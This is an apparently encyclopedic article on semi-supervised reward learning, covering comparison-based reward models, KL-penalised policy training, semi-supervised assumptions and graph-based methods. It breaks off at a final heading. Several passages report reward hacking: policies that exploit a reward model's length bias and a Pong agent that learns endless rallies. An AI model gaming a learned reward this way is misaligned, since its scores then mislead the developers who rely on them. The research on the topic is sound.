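# Semi-supervised reward learning when the unlabelled data come from a policy optimised against the reward

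## Reward models, policies and unlabelled outputs

Semi-supervised reward learning trains a reward model, a function that scores an AI system's outputs, on a small set of outputs that people have judged and a much larger set that they have not. Developers use reward models when people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it, as with a faithful summary or a backflip by a simulated robot. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for making AI systems act as their users intend, proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the system to score well on it.

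In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the system that produces the outputs is called the policy. The true reward of an output is the score that the trusted judge would give it if asked. The learned reward is the score that the current reward model gives it. Training the policy raises the learned reward, and the developer hopes that the true reward will rise too.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

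Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to choose between two summaries of the same Reddit post.

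The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of output *y* for prompt *x*, the predicted probability that the judge picks *y*₁ over *y*₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picked the first summary, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller picked the second, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large.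 This method remains the most common way to train a reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). This matters when labelling single outputs automatically, because a score of 2 on one prompt may indicate a worse output than a score of 1 on another. For this reason, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences from few comparisons, centres the scores on the mean of each pair.

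The labels are also noisy. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and labellers agreed with researchers on 77%. A reward model therefore estimates the true reward from labels that people often disagree on and that cover a rather narrow range of outputs.

### Training a policy against the scores

Training starts from a reference policy, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written examples. The policy produces an output for each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The usual objective is expected learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

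$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and r̂ the learned reward. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give two general reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs and keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid.

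Under the policy that maximises this objective, each output's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r̂/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two summaries are equally likely under the reference policy and their learned rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the policy therefore almost always produces the higher-scoring summary rather than the other, even if the one-point difference is a scoring error.

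### Few labels, many outputs

Policies need to train on far more of their own behaviour than people can label. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million prompt-and-output pairs, with about 5,000 human comparisons for style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. The released summarisation dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Collecting the training set took thousands of labeller hours, and doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

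Human preference labels still cost much more than unlabelled outputs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as one of the smaller ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs about $1.30, while generating a pair of outputs with one language model and judging them with another costs one to two cents. The outputs alone cost even less, since that estimate includes the judging.

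One response is to drop the human labels altogether. Banerjee and colleagues found that machine-judged pairs did at least as well as human-judged ones at every budget where they trained on both, which matters to anyone with a small budget. But they measured success with another language model, which agreed with each of two human annotators on 66% to 78% of a small sample. A machine judge is also a learned scorer with errors of its own, so it can provide many labels at low cost without providing many trusted ones.

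The standard procedure uses the unjudged outputs to train the policy but not the reward model. Semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, offers ways to train the reward model on them too, provided that the clusters and spread of the data reflect the true labels.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the reinforcement-learning version of the problem in a 2016 blog post, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An agent acts in many episodes, each a complete attempt at a task (for a summariser, one post and one summary). It receives the reward only in the labelled episodes, but its performance in all of them counts. An ordinary algorithm could learn from the labelled episodes alone, but very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode were labelled.

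In the post's setup, episodes may be labelled at random, or the agent may request labels where they would help most, which is a form of active learning. Christiano and colleagues used active learning in their 2017 experiments with video clips. They trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This crude rule did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

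Work on language models has since used the same set-up. *TraPO* (2025) trains a model to reason on a few problems with known answers and many without. For those without, the reward depends on agreement among the model's own answers. With 10% of the labels, it came close to the performance of full supervision. Without any labels, such training can make a model confidently wrong, because its answers can agree and still be incorrect.

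### Four origins of unlabelled data

Semi-supervised methods mostly don't consider how the unlabelled data were produced. In reward learning, a person or model produced each output for a reason, and that reason affects what a learner can infer from the output.

The simplest source of unlabelled outputs is a fixed pool that developers collected before training the reward model and independently of it, so the model's errors did not affect which outputs entered the pool. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) uses logged data of this kind, in settings such as robotics and healthcare where new trials are expensive or unethical. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses existing fine-tuning datasets and labels each response as winning or losing according to a learned threshold.

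Unlabelled outputs can also come from the reference policy. Developers can sample as many as they want, and the distribution stays fixed while the reward model changes. However, a trained policy may produce outputs that the reference policy almost never does, and a reward model that has learned only from reference outputs has to extrapolate to them.

A third sort of data comes from a demonstrator pursuing the true reward, such as a person who writes summaries as well as they can. Because the demonstrator was trying to produce good outputs, the fact that an output exists is evidence that it is good. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, relies on this. The evidence is imperfect because demonstrators don't always succeed. In the summarisation project, for example, labellers preferred a fairly small trained policy's summaries 61% of the time over those that Reddit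 users had written for their own posts.

The last origin is a policy that developers have optimised against the learned reward. Its outputs are policy-shaped data. They can look much like a demonstrator's, with some kinds of output common and others nearly absent, but the pattern comes from the learned reward. In the formula for the optimal policy, an output's frequency relative to the reference policy depends on the score the reward model already gives it. A learner that treats frequency as a sign of quality therefore relearns the reward model's existing scores. Some methods take their unlabelled data from this source. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* describes one, SPA, which generates new pairs of responses during training and labels them with the implicit reward of the model being trained.

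### A summariser with a taste for length

In their summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit also made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. So the reward model gave some credit for length that people did not, and the trained policies wrote longer summaries. The harm was modest in this case, since people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time with length held constant.

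Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a policy to answer open-ended questions, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in learned reward remained. On technical questions 53% remained, so length accounted for only part of the gain there. For both kinds of question, the answers before and after training barely overlapped in length.

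A developer might then use these long outputs, unlabelled, to try to improve the reward model. If the current reward model labels them, each label repeats the undeserved credit for length. The outputs also form a dense group, but optimisation produced that group, and its members may have only length in common. The data contain almost no short, good answers that would contradict the error. Retraining on these outputs is likely to strengthen the reward model's bias towards length, and a policy trained against the retrained model would produce still longer outputs for the next round.

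Length is easy to measure but has proved awkward to correct for. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found length biases in all five reward models they tested, though several of the newer ones marked down correct answers for being wordy instead of favouring long answers. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during training and got shorter responses, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Correcting a known error in the reward may therefore push the policy towards an unknown one.

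Developers also can't just leave the policy's outputs out of the training data, because the reward model has to score those outputs correctly and labels from elsewhere may not cover them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarisation policy with a reward model that kept receiving labels on fresh outputs, and another with a reward model that had learned only from the original language model's outputs. People preferred the first policy's summaries 71% of the time. Continuing to collect labels made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

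In those experiments, people labelled the new outputs. A labeller who reads a few of the long summaries and finds them padded gives the reward model information it lacked. It is much less clear what the thousands of unread summaries can add. When do such outputs improve the reward model, when do they entrench its errors, and how should training change in response?

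## The smoothness, cluster and manifold assumptions

A reward model can learn from unlabelled summaries only which kinds of output are common and which are rare. To infer the true reward from this, most semi-supervised methods rely on an assumption about smoothness, clusters or low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds). Any of these assumptions can fail, even in a small example.

Researchers developed these assumptions mainly for classification, where each input has a label such as "good" or "bad". Here z is an input (for a reward model, a prompt and a response), p(z) is the density of inputs around z, and p(label | z) is the probability of each label given z.

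### How density can inform labels

Labelled examples are evidence about p(label | z), but unlabelled ones are evidence only about p(z). *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning*, gives the basic condition that what the learner finds out about p(z) from unlabelled data must be useful for inferring p(label | z). Otherwise, the unlabelled data can't improve the predictions and may make them worse.

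The chapter illustrates this with handwritten 0s and 1s. A shape on the boundary between the two would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. The boundary therefore runs through a sparse region, which a learner can find without labels. It then needs only about one label on each side to match the sides to the digits. Density is informative here because the people who produced the data were aiming at one digit or the other and seldom wrote anything in between.

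Balcan and Blum (2010), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, turn this idea into a general framework. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules and a measure of compatibility, which scores how well each rule suits the distribution of inputs. One such measure favours rules with little data near their boundaries. Unlabelled data help to the extent that the true rule is compatible and most of the false ones are not. If the inputs fill a ball evenly, every rule is equally compatible and the unlabelled data eliminate none of them.

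### Smoothness and touching clusters

In ordinary supervised learning, the smoothness assumption is that points close together have similar labels. Without something like it, nobody could generalise from a finite training set. In the semi-supervised version, two points that are close together in a high-density region should have similar labels. This extends along chains of points, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all in a dense region, A and C should have similar labels even when they are far apart. Points on opposite sides of a sparse region may have quite different labels. Unlabelled data help to locate the dense regions, and so to identify which points should share a known label.

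*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives a simple case where looking for a boundary in a sparse region goes wrong. Points labelled "minus" follow a bell curve centred at 0, and equally common points labelled "plus" follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 1, where a point is equally likely to have either label. But the two curves merge into a single hump, so the combined data are also densest at 1. A learner that looks for a sparse boundary will move it towards a tail, which puts nearly every point on the same side and mislabels about half of them.

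A visible dip between the clusters doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, the second curve is centred at 4 and is twice as wide as the first, so the combined data have two humps, but the least dense point still lies to one side of the best boundary. Adding the two classes' error rates gives about 0.17 at the best boundary and 0.21 at the least dense point. They also construct an extreme case in which placing the boundary at the least dense point doubles the error. In each example, each source has a single peak and produces only one label, which is about as favourable as a clustered problem gets, and a learner that ignored the unlabelled data would do well with few labels.

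### The cluster assumption and mixed clusters

The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class, though one class can occupy several clusters. If a cluster is defined as a set of points connected by short paths through dense regions, this is a special case of the semi-supervised smoothness assumption, applied to classification. It also amounts to assuming that the decision boundary lies in a low-density region, because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster.

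Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 responses that look alike, 700 good and 300 bad, and a learner gives the whole cluster the label of one response picked at random. The learner mislabels 300 responses if the one it picks is good and 700 if it is bad, or 420 on average. Adding a million unlabelled responses from the same cluster would leave the expected error rate at 42%. Getting more labels and using the majority label lowers the rate to 30%, but it can't go lower while the learner gives the whole cluster one label.

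### The manifold assumption and a folded sheet

The manifold assumption is that high-dimensional data lie roughly on a low-dimensional surface. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable have thousands of pixel values each, but if only the angle varies, the photographs lie along a one-dimensional curve. The assumption doesn't involve labels, so methods that use it also assume that labels change slowly along the surface. If the surface is treated as the dense regions of the data, this is the ordinary smoothness assumption, with distance measured along the surface instead of straight through space. Working on the surface can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, because the number needed to map out a space grows exponentially with its dimensions.

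The two distances can differ greatly where the surface bends. For example, a long sheet of paper might be loosely rolled so that neighbouring layers are 1 cm apart, with labels that change along the sheet. Two points on facing layers may be 1 cm apart through the air and 30 cm apart along the paper. If the sampled points are 3 cm apart on the sheet, a point's nearest neighbour is often on another layer, and a learner that links nearest neighbours will spread labels from one layer to the next. With a sample every 2 mm, the nearest neighbours are on the same layer, so the learner can spread labels along the sheet. More unlabelled data therefore help here, unlike in the mixed cluster, although a tighter roll needs more of them.

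### What unlabelled data can save

To measure how much unlabelled data help without assuming any link between the density of inputs and their labels, theorists usually count the labels a learner needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

Ben-David and colleagues studied the best possible case for semi-supervised learning, in which the learner knows p(z) exactly. They considered one of the simplest tasks, finding a threshold on a line with positive points to the left and negative points to the right. A supervised learner can put the threshold at the rightmost positive example, and needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A learner that knows the density can put it between the last positive and first negative examples, with equal probability on either side, and needs about half as many labels. For an error of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the supervised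 learner needs about 3,000 labels and the semi-supervised learner about 1,500, ignoring a smaller term. They also proved that no semi-supervised learner can do much better when the distribution is smooth.

Their proof shows why density contributes so little. Stretching the crowded parts of the line and squeezing the empty ones can turn any smooth distribution into an even one, and a threshold remains a threshold. A distribution with two clear clusters is therefore no easier to learn on than an even one, unless something links the clusters to the labels. Ben-David and colleagues found that the saving was also at most a constant factor for noisy labels and for rules made of several intervals, and they conjectured that every class of rules has some such constant. They argue that even under a strong formal version of the cluster assumption, the saving is at most a factor equal to the number of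 dimensions. That limit is loose for text, since embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Whether the conjecture holds depends on how rich the class of rules is. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, confirmed it in large part for classes with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. But their limit on the saving grows with the VC dimension, and the saving can be unlimited when that dimension is infinite.

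In their example, each input is a string of *n* bits, and the label equals one of the bits, but the learner doesn't know which. Unlabelled strings show which bits nearly always agree, and the learner can treat those as a single candidate. For certain families of distributions, the number of labels it needs then doesn't depend on *n*, while a supervised learner needs more as *n* grows. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) later showed in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* that the saving for this class grows as log *n*, so going from a thousand bits to a million roughly doubles it. They found no saving for the class of all functions. Unlabelled data can therefore help without any link between clusters and labels, but only when the learner already has a restricted set of rules to choose from.

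Savings can be much larger when the labels do follow the clusters. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, assume that the data come from several connected regions. Within each region the density stays above some minimum and labels vary smoothly, while at the edge the density drops abruptly. The benefit then depends on how wide the gap between regions is compared with the average spacing of the points, which is about *n*^(−1/*d*) for *n* points in *d* dimensions. Unlabelled data help when the gap is too narrow to detect from the labelled points alone but wide enough to detect from the unlabelled points. If the gap is wide compared with the spacing of the labelled points, those points already reveal it and unlabelled data add nothing. If it is narrower than the spacing of the unlabelled points, neither kind of data reveals it.

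Ignoring constants, 100 labelled points in a unit square are about 0.1 apart, and a million unlabelled points are about 0.001 apart. Only the unlabelled points are close enough together to show a gap of 0.02. In ten dimensions, the same sets are about 0.63 and 0.25 apart, and neither shows the gap. This is a serious obstacle for methods that work directly with distances between embeddings, unless the responses lie near a low-dimensional surface.

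Where the unlabelled points do reveal the regions, and one region is mostly positive and the other mostly negative, a semi-supervised learner's error can fall exponentially with the number of labels. This requires the number of unlabelled points to grow exponentially with the number of labelled ones. If the gap between the regions is too narrow for the labelled points to resolve, a supervised learner's error falls only as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of labels and *d* is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many labels.

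Overlapping regions can also be manageable, because the density jumps where they overlap, and a learner with enough unlabelled data can treat the overlap as a separate region. This doesn't contradict the touching-clusters example, because bell curves have no such jumps. Singh and colleagues also describe a result by Niyogi for manifolds, in which the surfaces grow more complicated as the number of labels increases. Any supervised learner's error then stays above a fixed level, while a semi-supervised learner with unlimited unlabelled data can bring its error towards zero. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) points out that subtle differences in set-up can lead to opposite conclusions about unlabelled data. The optimistic results mostly require the labels to follow the distribution of the inputs, a restriction that the pessimistic results mostly lack.

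### Expansion, or how correct labels outvote wrong ones

With neural networks, a common approach is self-training. One model predicts labels for the unlabelled inputs, and a new model trains on these pseudo-labels. One might expect the new model to copy the old one's mistakes, yet in practice it often makes fewer. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain this with a condition called expansion. Let *Pᵢ* be the distribution of inputs in class *i*, and let *N*(*V*) be all the neighbours of the inputs in a set *V*, including *V* itself. Neighbours are inputs that small changes, such as a slight crop of an image, can connect. The class has (*a*, *c*)-expansion if

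$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad \text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a.$$

If *c* is 6, for example, any group that makes up 5% of the class has a neighbourhood that covers at least 30% of it, so no small part of the class is isolated from the rest. Wei and colleagues also require separation, meaning that only a small fraction μ of inputs may lie next to an input with a different true label.

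Suppose the old model mislabels 10% of the good responses, *c* is 6, and training pushes the new model to give neighbours the same label. If the new model copies all the mistakes, it must also mislabel their neighbours, and together these make up at least 60% of the class. Only 10% of the class has wrong pseudo-labels, so the new model would differ from correct pseudo-labels on at least 50% of it. If it labels the entire class correctly, it differs from the pseudo-labels only on the 10% that are wrong. Matching the pseudo-labels as closely as possible therefore favours the correct labelling.

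The full theorem requires *c* to exceed 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of each class. Then

$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error}) \;+\; \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With *c* = 6 and 10% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the limit is 4% plus 2.4μ. Wei and colleagues prove that high-dimensional Gaussian distributions, and smoothly bent versions of them, can expand by a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. The expansion condition applies to the whole population of inputs and generally fails for the training sample, whose points are too far apart to be neighbours. A neural network can still benefit, because it learns a rule that extends to the inputs between the training points.

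The argument depends on the push for consistency, because without it a flexible enough network could fit every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) requires only that the model give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, and that expansion hold for the sets of right and wrong answers that such a model can produce. To correct its teacher, the model needs inputs with correct pseudo-labels to have enough neighbours among those with wrong ones. To do well on inputs that the teacher left unlabelled, it needs those inputs to have neighbours among the labelled ones.

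They tested this on film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used sentence embeddings. On negative reviews the teacher's error was 11% and the student's 4%, in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews the student did slightly worse than the teacher, with an error of 35% against the teacher's 33%. The estimated expansion was also lower for positive reviews, at 0.50 compared with 0.85 for negative ones, and the theory did not guarantee improvement there. On reviews the teacher had skipped, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

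A student that saw only word counts could have copied the teacher perfectly by giving weight only to those two words, and it would then have learned nothing. A reward model that retrains on its own scores also learns nothing, unless it gets fresh labels or must satisfy a consistency constraint that those scores violate.

### What counts as a nearby response

For rewards, the smoothness assumption is that similar responses to the same prompt have similar true rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the better of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 about 52% of the time. But over a chain of similar responses with 50 such steps, the reward can change by five points, and a judge would prefer the better end over 99% of the time. Inferring labels along a chain is therefore less reliable for a graded reward than for a category, and *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*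 notes that it is unclear how useful the assumption is for numerical labels.

In reward learning, the cluster assumption is that responses of one kind are nearly all good or nearly all bad. It holds by construction for a maths problem if the judge checks only the final answer and the learner groups responses by that answer. It is less plausible for summaries, which may cluster by length or tone. The manifold assumption is that responses vary in a few main ways, and that the true reward changes slowly along each.

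These assumptions depend on which responses count as neighbours. Lang and colleagues suggest two definitions for text: passages whose embeddings lie within a certain distance of each other, or fluent paraphrases. Paraphrases work well for the tone of a film review, because a positive review stays positive when reworded, but less well for anything that has to be exactly right.

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. A correct response can loop over `range(1, n+1)`, which stops at *n*. If the last digit is changed to give `range(1, n+2)`, the loop runs one step too far, and for *n* = 10 the function returns 66 instead of 55. A judge who runs the code gives the first program full marks and the second none.

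A correct program and one with an off-by-one error can differ by a single character, so their embeddings are probably very close. Both kinds of program are common, so the two lie close together in a dense region but have opposite true rewards, which breaks the smoothness assumption. They also break the cluster assumption, because one cluster contains both labels, and the manifold assumption, because the reward jumps between neighbouring points on any manifold that contains them. A one-character change can also invalidate a proof. For every whole number *n*, *n*² + *n* is divisible by 2, but a proof that relies on its being divisible by 3 fails at *n* = 1. People make such mistakes too, so the assumptions can fail even when the data don't come from a policy trained against a reward model.

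In the expansion analysis, pairs like these increase μ. If 5% of responses have a neighbour with the opposite true label, the limit in the earlier example rises from 4% to 16%. This exceeds the pseudo-labels' 10% error, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

A developer can define neighbours more strictly, for instance by allowing only changes to variable names or to the prose around a formula. This lowers μ, but leaves each response with fewer neighbours and so tends to lower *c*. A developer could also treat two programs as neighbours when they return the same results on many test inputs. That would separate the two loops above and connect correct programs that look nothing alike. But anyone who can run such tests and knows what the results should be can already judge most of the programs directly.

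## Transductive and graph-based methods

Transductive learning predicts labels only for a given set of unlabelled points, whereas inductive learning produces a rule that can label any point. For example, a developer with 100 judged summaries and 10,000 unjudged ones may need scores only for those 10,000. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, introduced transduction in the 1970s.

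### Vapnik's case for transduction

In his chapter of the textbook by Chapelle and colleagues, Vapnik advises against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one that matters. A rule that scores every possible summary is far more general than the developer needs, because the developer has only a limited set of summaries to score.

He backs this up with a bound on the error. Once the points are fixed, many rules become interchangeable because they label all of those points in the same way. For example, take 200 points on a line and rules that call everything left of a threshold good. There are infinitely many thresholds, but only 201 ways to label the points. Suppose a random half of the points, ℓ = 100, have labels. With probability at least 1 − η, every one of *N* candidate labellings then satisfies

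$$\text{error on unlabelled points} \;\le\; \text{error on labelled points} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\eta)}{\ell}}.$$

With 95% confidence, the last term is 0.29 for all 201 labellings. If the developer considers only the ten labellings with the widest gap around the threshold, the term falls to 0.23. The developer can pick those ten by looking at all 200 points, but must choose them before seeing any labels. An inductive learner that ignores the unlabelled points can't use them to shorten the list.

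The textbook ends with an invented debate on whether transduction is easier than induction. One character points out that a transductive method can handle any input by adding it as a single unlabelled point, so repeating this for every input yields a general rule. Another replies that this argument fails when there is more than one unlabelled point. A second objection is that transduction approaches induction as the number of unlabelled points grows. By Vapnik's reasoning, the task should then get harder, but extra data shouldn't make a task harder.

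The book's editors attribute the gains of transductive methods to the information in the unlabelled points, and knew of no experiment that showed a benefit from the restriction to predicting only those points' labels in itself. Labelling only a fixed set of points is also of limited use in reward learning, because a policy in training keeps producing new outputs. The developer needs a rule that covers new outputs, or has to rerun the method on each batch.

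### The transductive support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the flat boundary that has the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest labelled point. The transductive version also includes unlabelled points when measuring the margin. Suppose responses lie on a line, with a bad one at 0 and a good one at 10. An ordinary SVM puts the boundary at 5. If we add unlabelled responses at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the widest gap runs from 6 to 9, so the transductive SVM puts the boundary at 7.5 and labels everything up to 6 as bad.

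In general no boundary leaves every point outside the margin, so the method allows exceptions at a price. With labels of +1 and −1, it chooses the boundary (*w*, *b*) and the missing labels *y*\* together:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi,\,y^*}\;\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C^*\sum_j \xi^*_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot z_i + b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\qquad y^*_j(w\cdot z^*_j + b)\ge 1-\xi^*_j,\qquad \xi_i,\,\xi^*_j\ge 0.$$

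The margin is 1/‖*w*‖, so a smaller ‖*w*‖ means a wider margin. Each ξ measures how far a point falls short of the margin, and *C* and *C*\* set how heavily to penalise that shortfall for labelled and unlabelled points respectively.

For any given boundary, an unlabelled point's shortfall is smallest when the point takes the label of the side it is on. That shortfall is max(0, 1 − |*w*·*z* + *b*|), which is 1 on the boundary and falls to 0 at the edge of the margin. Penalising it therefore pushes the boundary into a region with few unlabelled points, consistent with the cluster assumption.

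Finding the best labels is hard, since 1,000 unlabelled points have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. In the textbook's chapter on the method, Thorsten Joachims reports that exact solvers could handle fewer than 100 unlabelled points in reasonable time. His own program handles up to 100,000 but isn't guaranteed to find the best labelling. It starts from an ordinary SVM's labels and swaps one positive and one negative label whenever that lowers the objective, while gradually raising *C*\*. It also keeps the share of positive labels fixed, because otherwise the widest margin in text classification usually comes from putting all the unlabelled documents in one class.

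Joachims tested the method on sorting Reuters news stories by topic. Its advantage over an ordinary SVM was largest when there were few labelled stories and many unlabelled ones. He also describes a test on news articles, where it nearly halved the error with 16 labelled examples, and one on protein functions, where it did significantly worse than an ordinary SVM.

He attributes the success with text to words occurring together by topic. Two documents about physics may share no informative words, yet other documents that share words with both can link them. This probably helps a reward model less, because a good and a bad answer to the same question use much the same vocabulary, so clusters of words are more likely to reflect the question than the quality of the answer.

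### Label propagation

Graph-based methods use links of this kind directly. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, worked out the theory of the standard method, label propagation, which has four steps:

1. Make every response a node in a graph, whether or not it has a label.
2. Connect similar responses with edges. Give the edge between responses *i* and *j* a weight *a*ᵢⱼ that falls with distance, for instance exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls.
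3. Clamp the known labels, which means holding them fixed throughout, and start all other values at 0.
4. Replace each unlabelled response's value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values, and repeat until the values settle.

Suppose a chain of four responses has equal edge weights, and the first response has label 1, the last has label 0 and the middle two have no label. The middle values are 0.5 and 0 after one round, 0.5 and 0.25 after two, and 0.625 and 0.25 after three. They settle at 2/3 and 1/3.

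The final values also follow from a formula. Let *W* hold the edge weights after dividing each row by its total, so that *W*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ/Σₖ*a*ᵢₖ. Let *L* stand for the labelled responses and *U* for the unlabelled ones. Then *W*_UU holds the weights that unlabelled responses give to one another, and *W*_UL those that they give to labelled responses. One round of averaging is

$$f_U \;\leftarrow\; W_{UU} f_U + W_{UL} f_L .$$

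The values have settled when a round leaves them unchanged, so that

$$f_U = W_{UU} f_U + W_{UL} f_L \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (I - W_{UU})\,f_U = W_{UL} f_L \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f_U = (I - W_{UU})^{-1} W_{UL} f_L .$$

The inverse exists if a path connects each unlabelled response to a labelled one. The starting values don't affect the final values, because repeated multiplication by *W*_UU shrinks their influence to zero.

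Zhu and colleagues interpret the result in two ways. In the first, a particle starts at an unlabelled response and moves at random from neighbour to neighbour, with probabilities given by *W*. The response's value is the probability that the particle reaches a response labelled 1 before one labelled 0. In the second, each edge is a resistor whose conductance increases with its weight. A battery holds the responses labelled 1 at one volt and those labelled 0 at zero volts, and each unlabelled response's value is its voltage.

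A case with a single unlabelled response shows both. People have given response G the label 1 and response B the label 0. Response E has no label, but its true reward is 0. Its edge to B has weight 1 and its edge to G has weight 0.1. Propagation gives E the value

$$f_E = \frac{1\times 0 + 0.1\times 1}{1 + 0.1} = \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 0.09 .$$

A particle at E moves to B with probability 10/11 and to G with probability 1/11. In the circuit, a 10-ohm resistor connects E to G and a 1-ohm resistor connects E to B, so the voltage at E is 1/11 of a volt. This estimate is close to the true reward because E resembles the bad response more than the good one. If the two weights were swapped, the estimate for E would be 0.91.

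### Setting the weights and the threshold

The predicted labels therefore depend heavily on the edge weights, which are hard to check with few labels. If σ is very large, all edges have similar weights and every response gets roughly the average label. If σ is very small, the nearest neighbour dominates, and the method amounts to finding the unlabelled response closest to any labelled one, copying the label across, and repeating. One bad link can then give the wrong label to every response labelled through it.

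Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the σ that makes the predictions most confident. But confidence is highest as σ approaches zero, where each response gets the same prediction as a neighbour, so they mix in uniform weights to prevent this.

They also found that classifying every value above 0.5 as positive tends to produce very unbalanced classes on real data. Their remedy, class mass normalisation, rescales the values so that the classes have the expected proportions, which works if those proportions are known. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, compared it with their own method on newsgroup posts about four topics. Class mass normalisation did very well with four labels, one per topic, which they attributed to the topics being nearly equal in size. It did worse with ten labels, because ten random labels gave a poor estimate of the proportions.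 In reward learning, the proportion of good responses is harder to know in advance than the proportion of posts on a given topic.

### Allowing for doubtful labels

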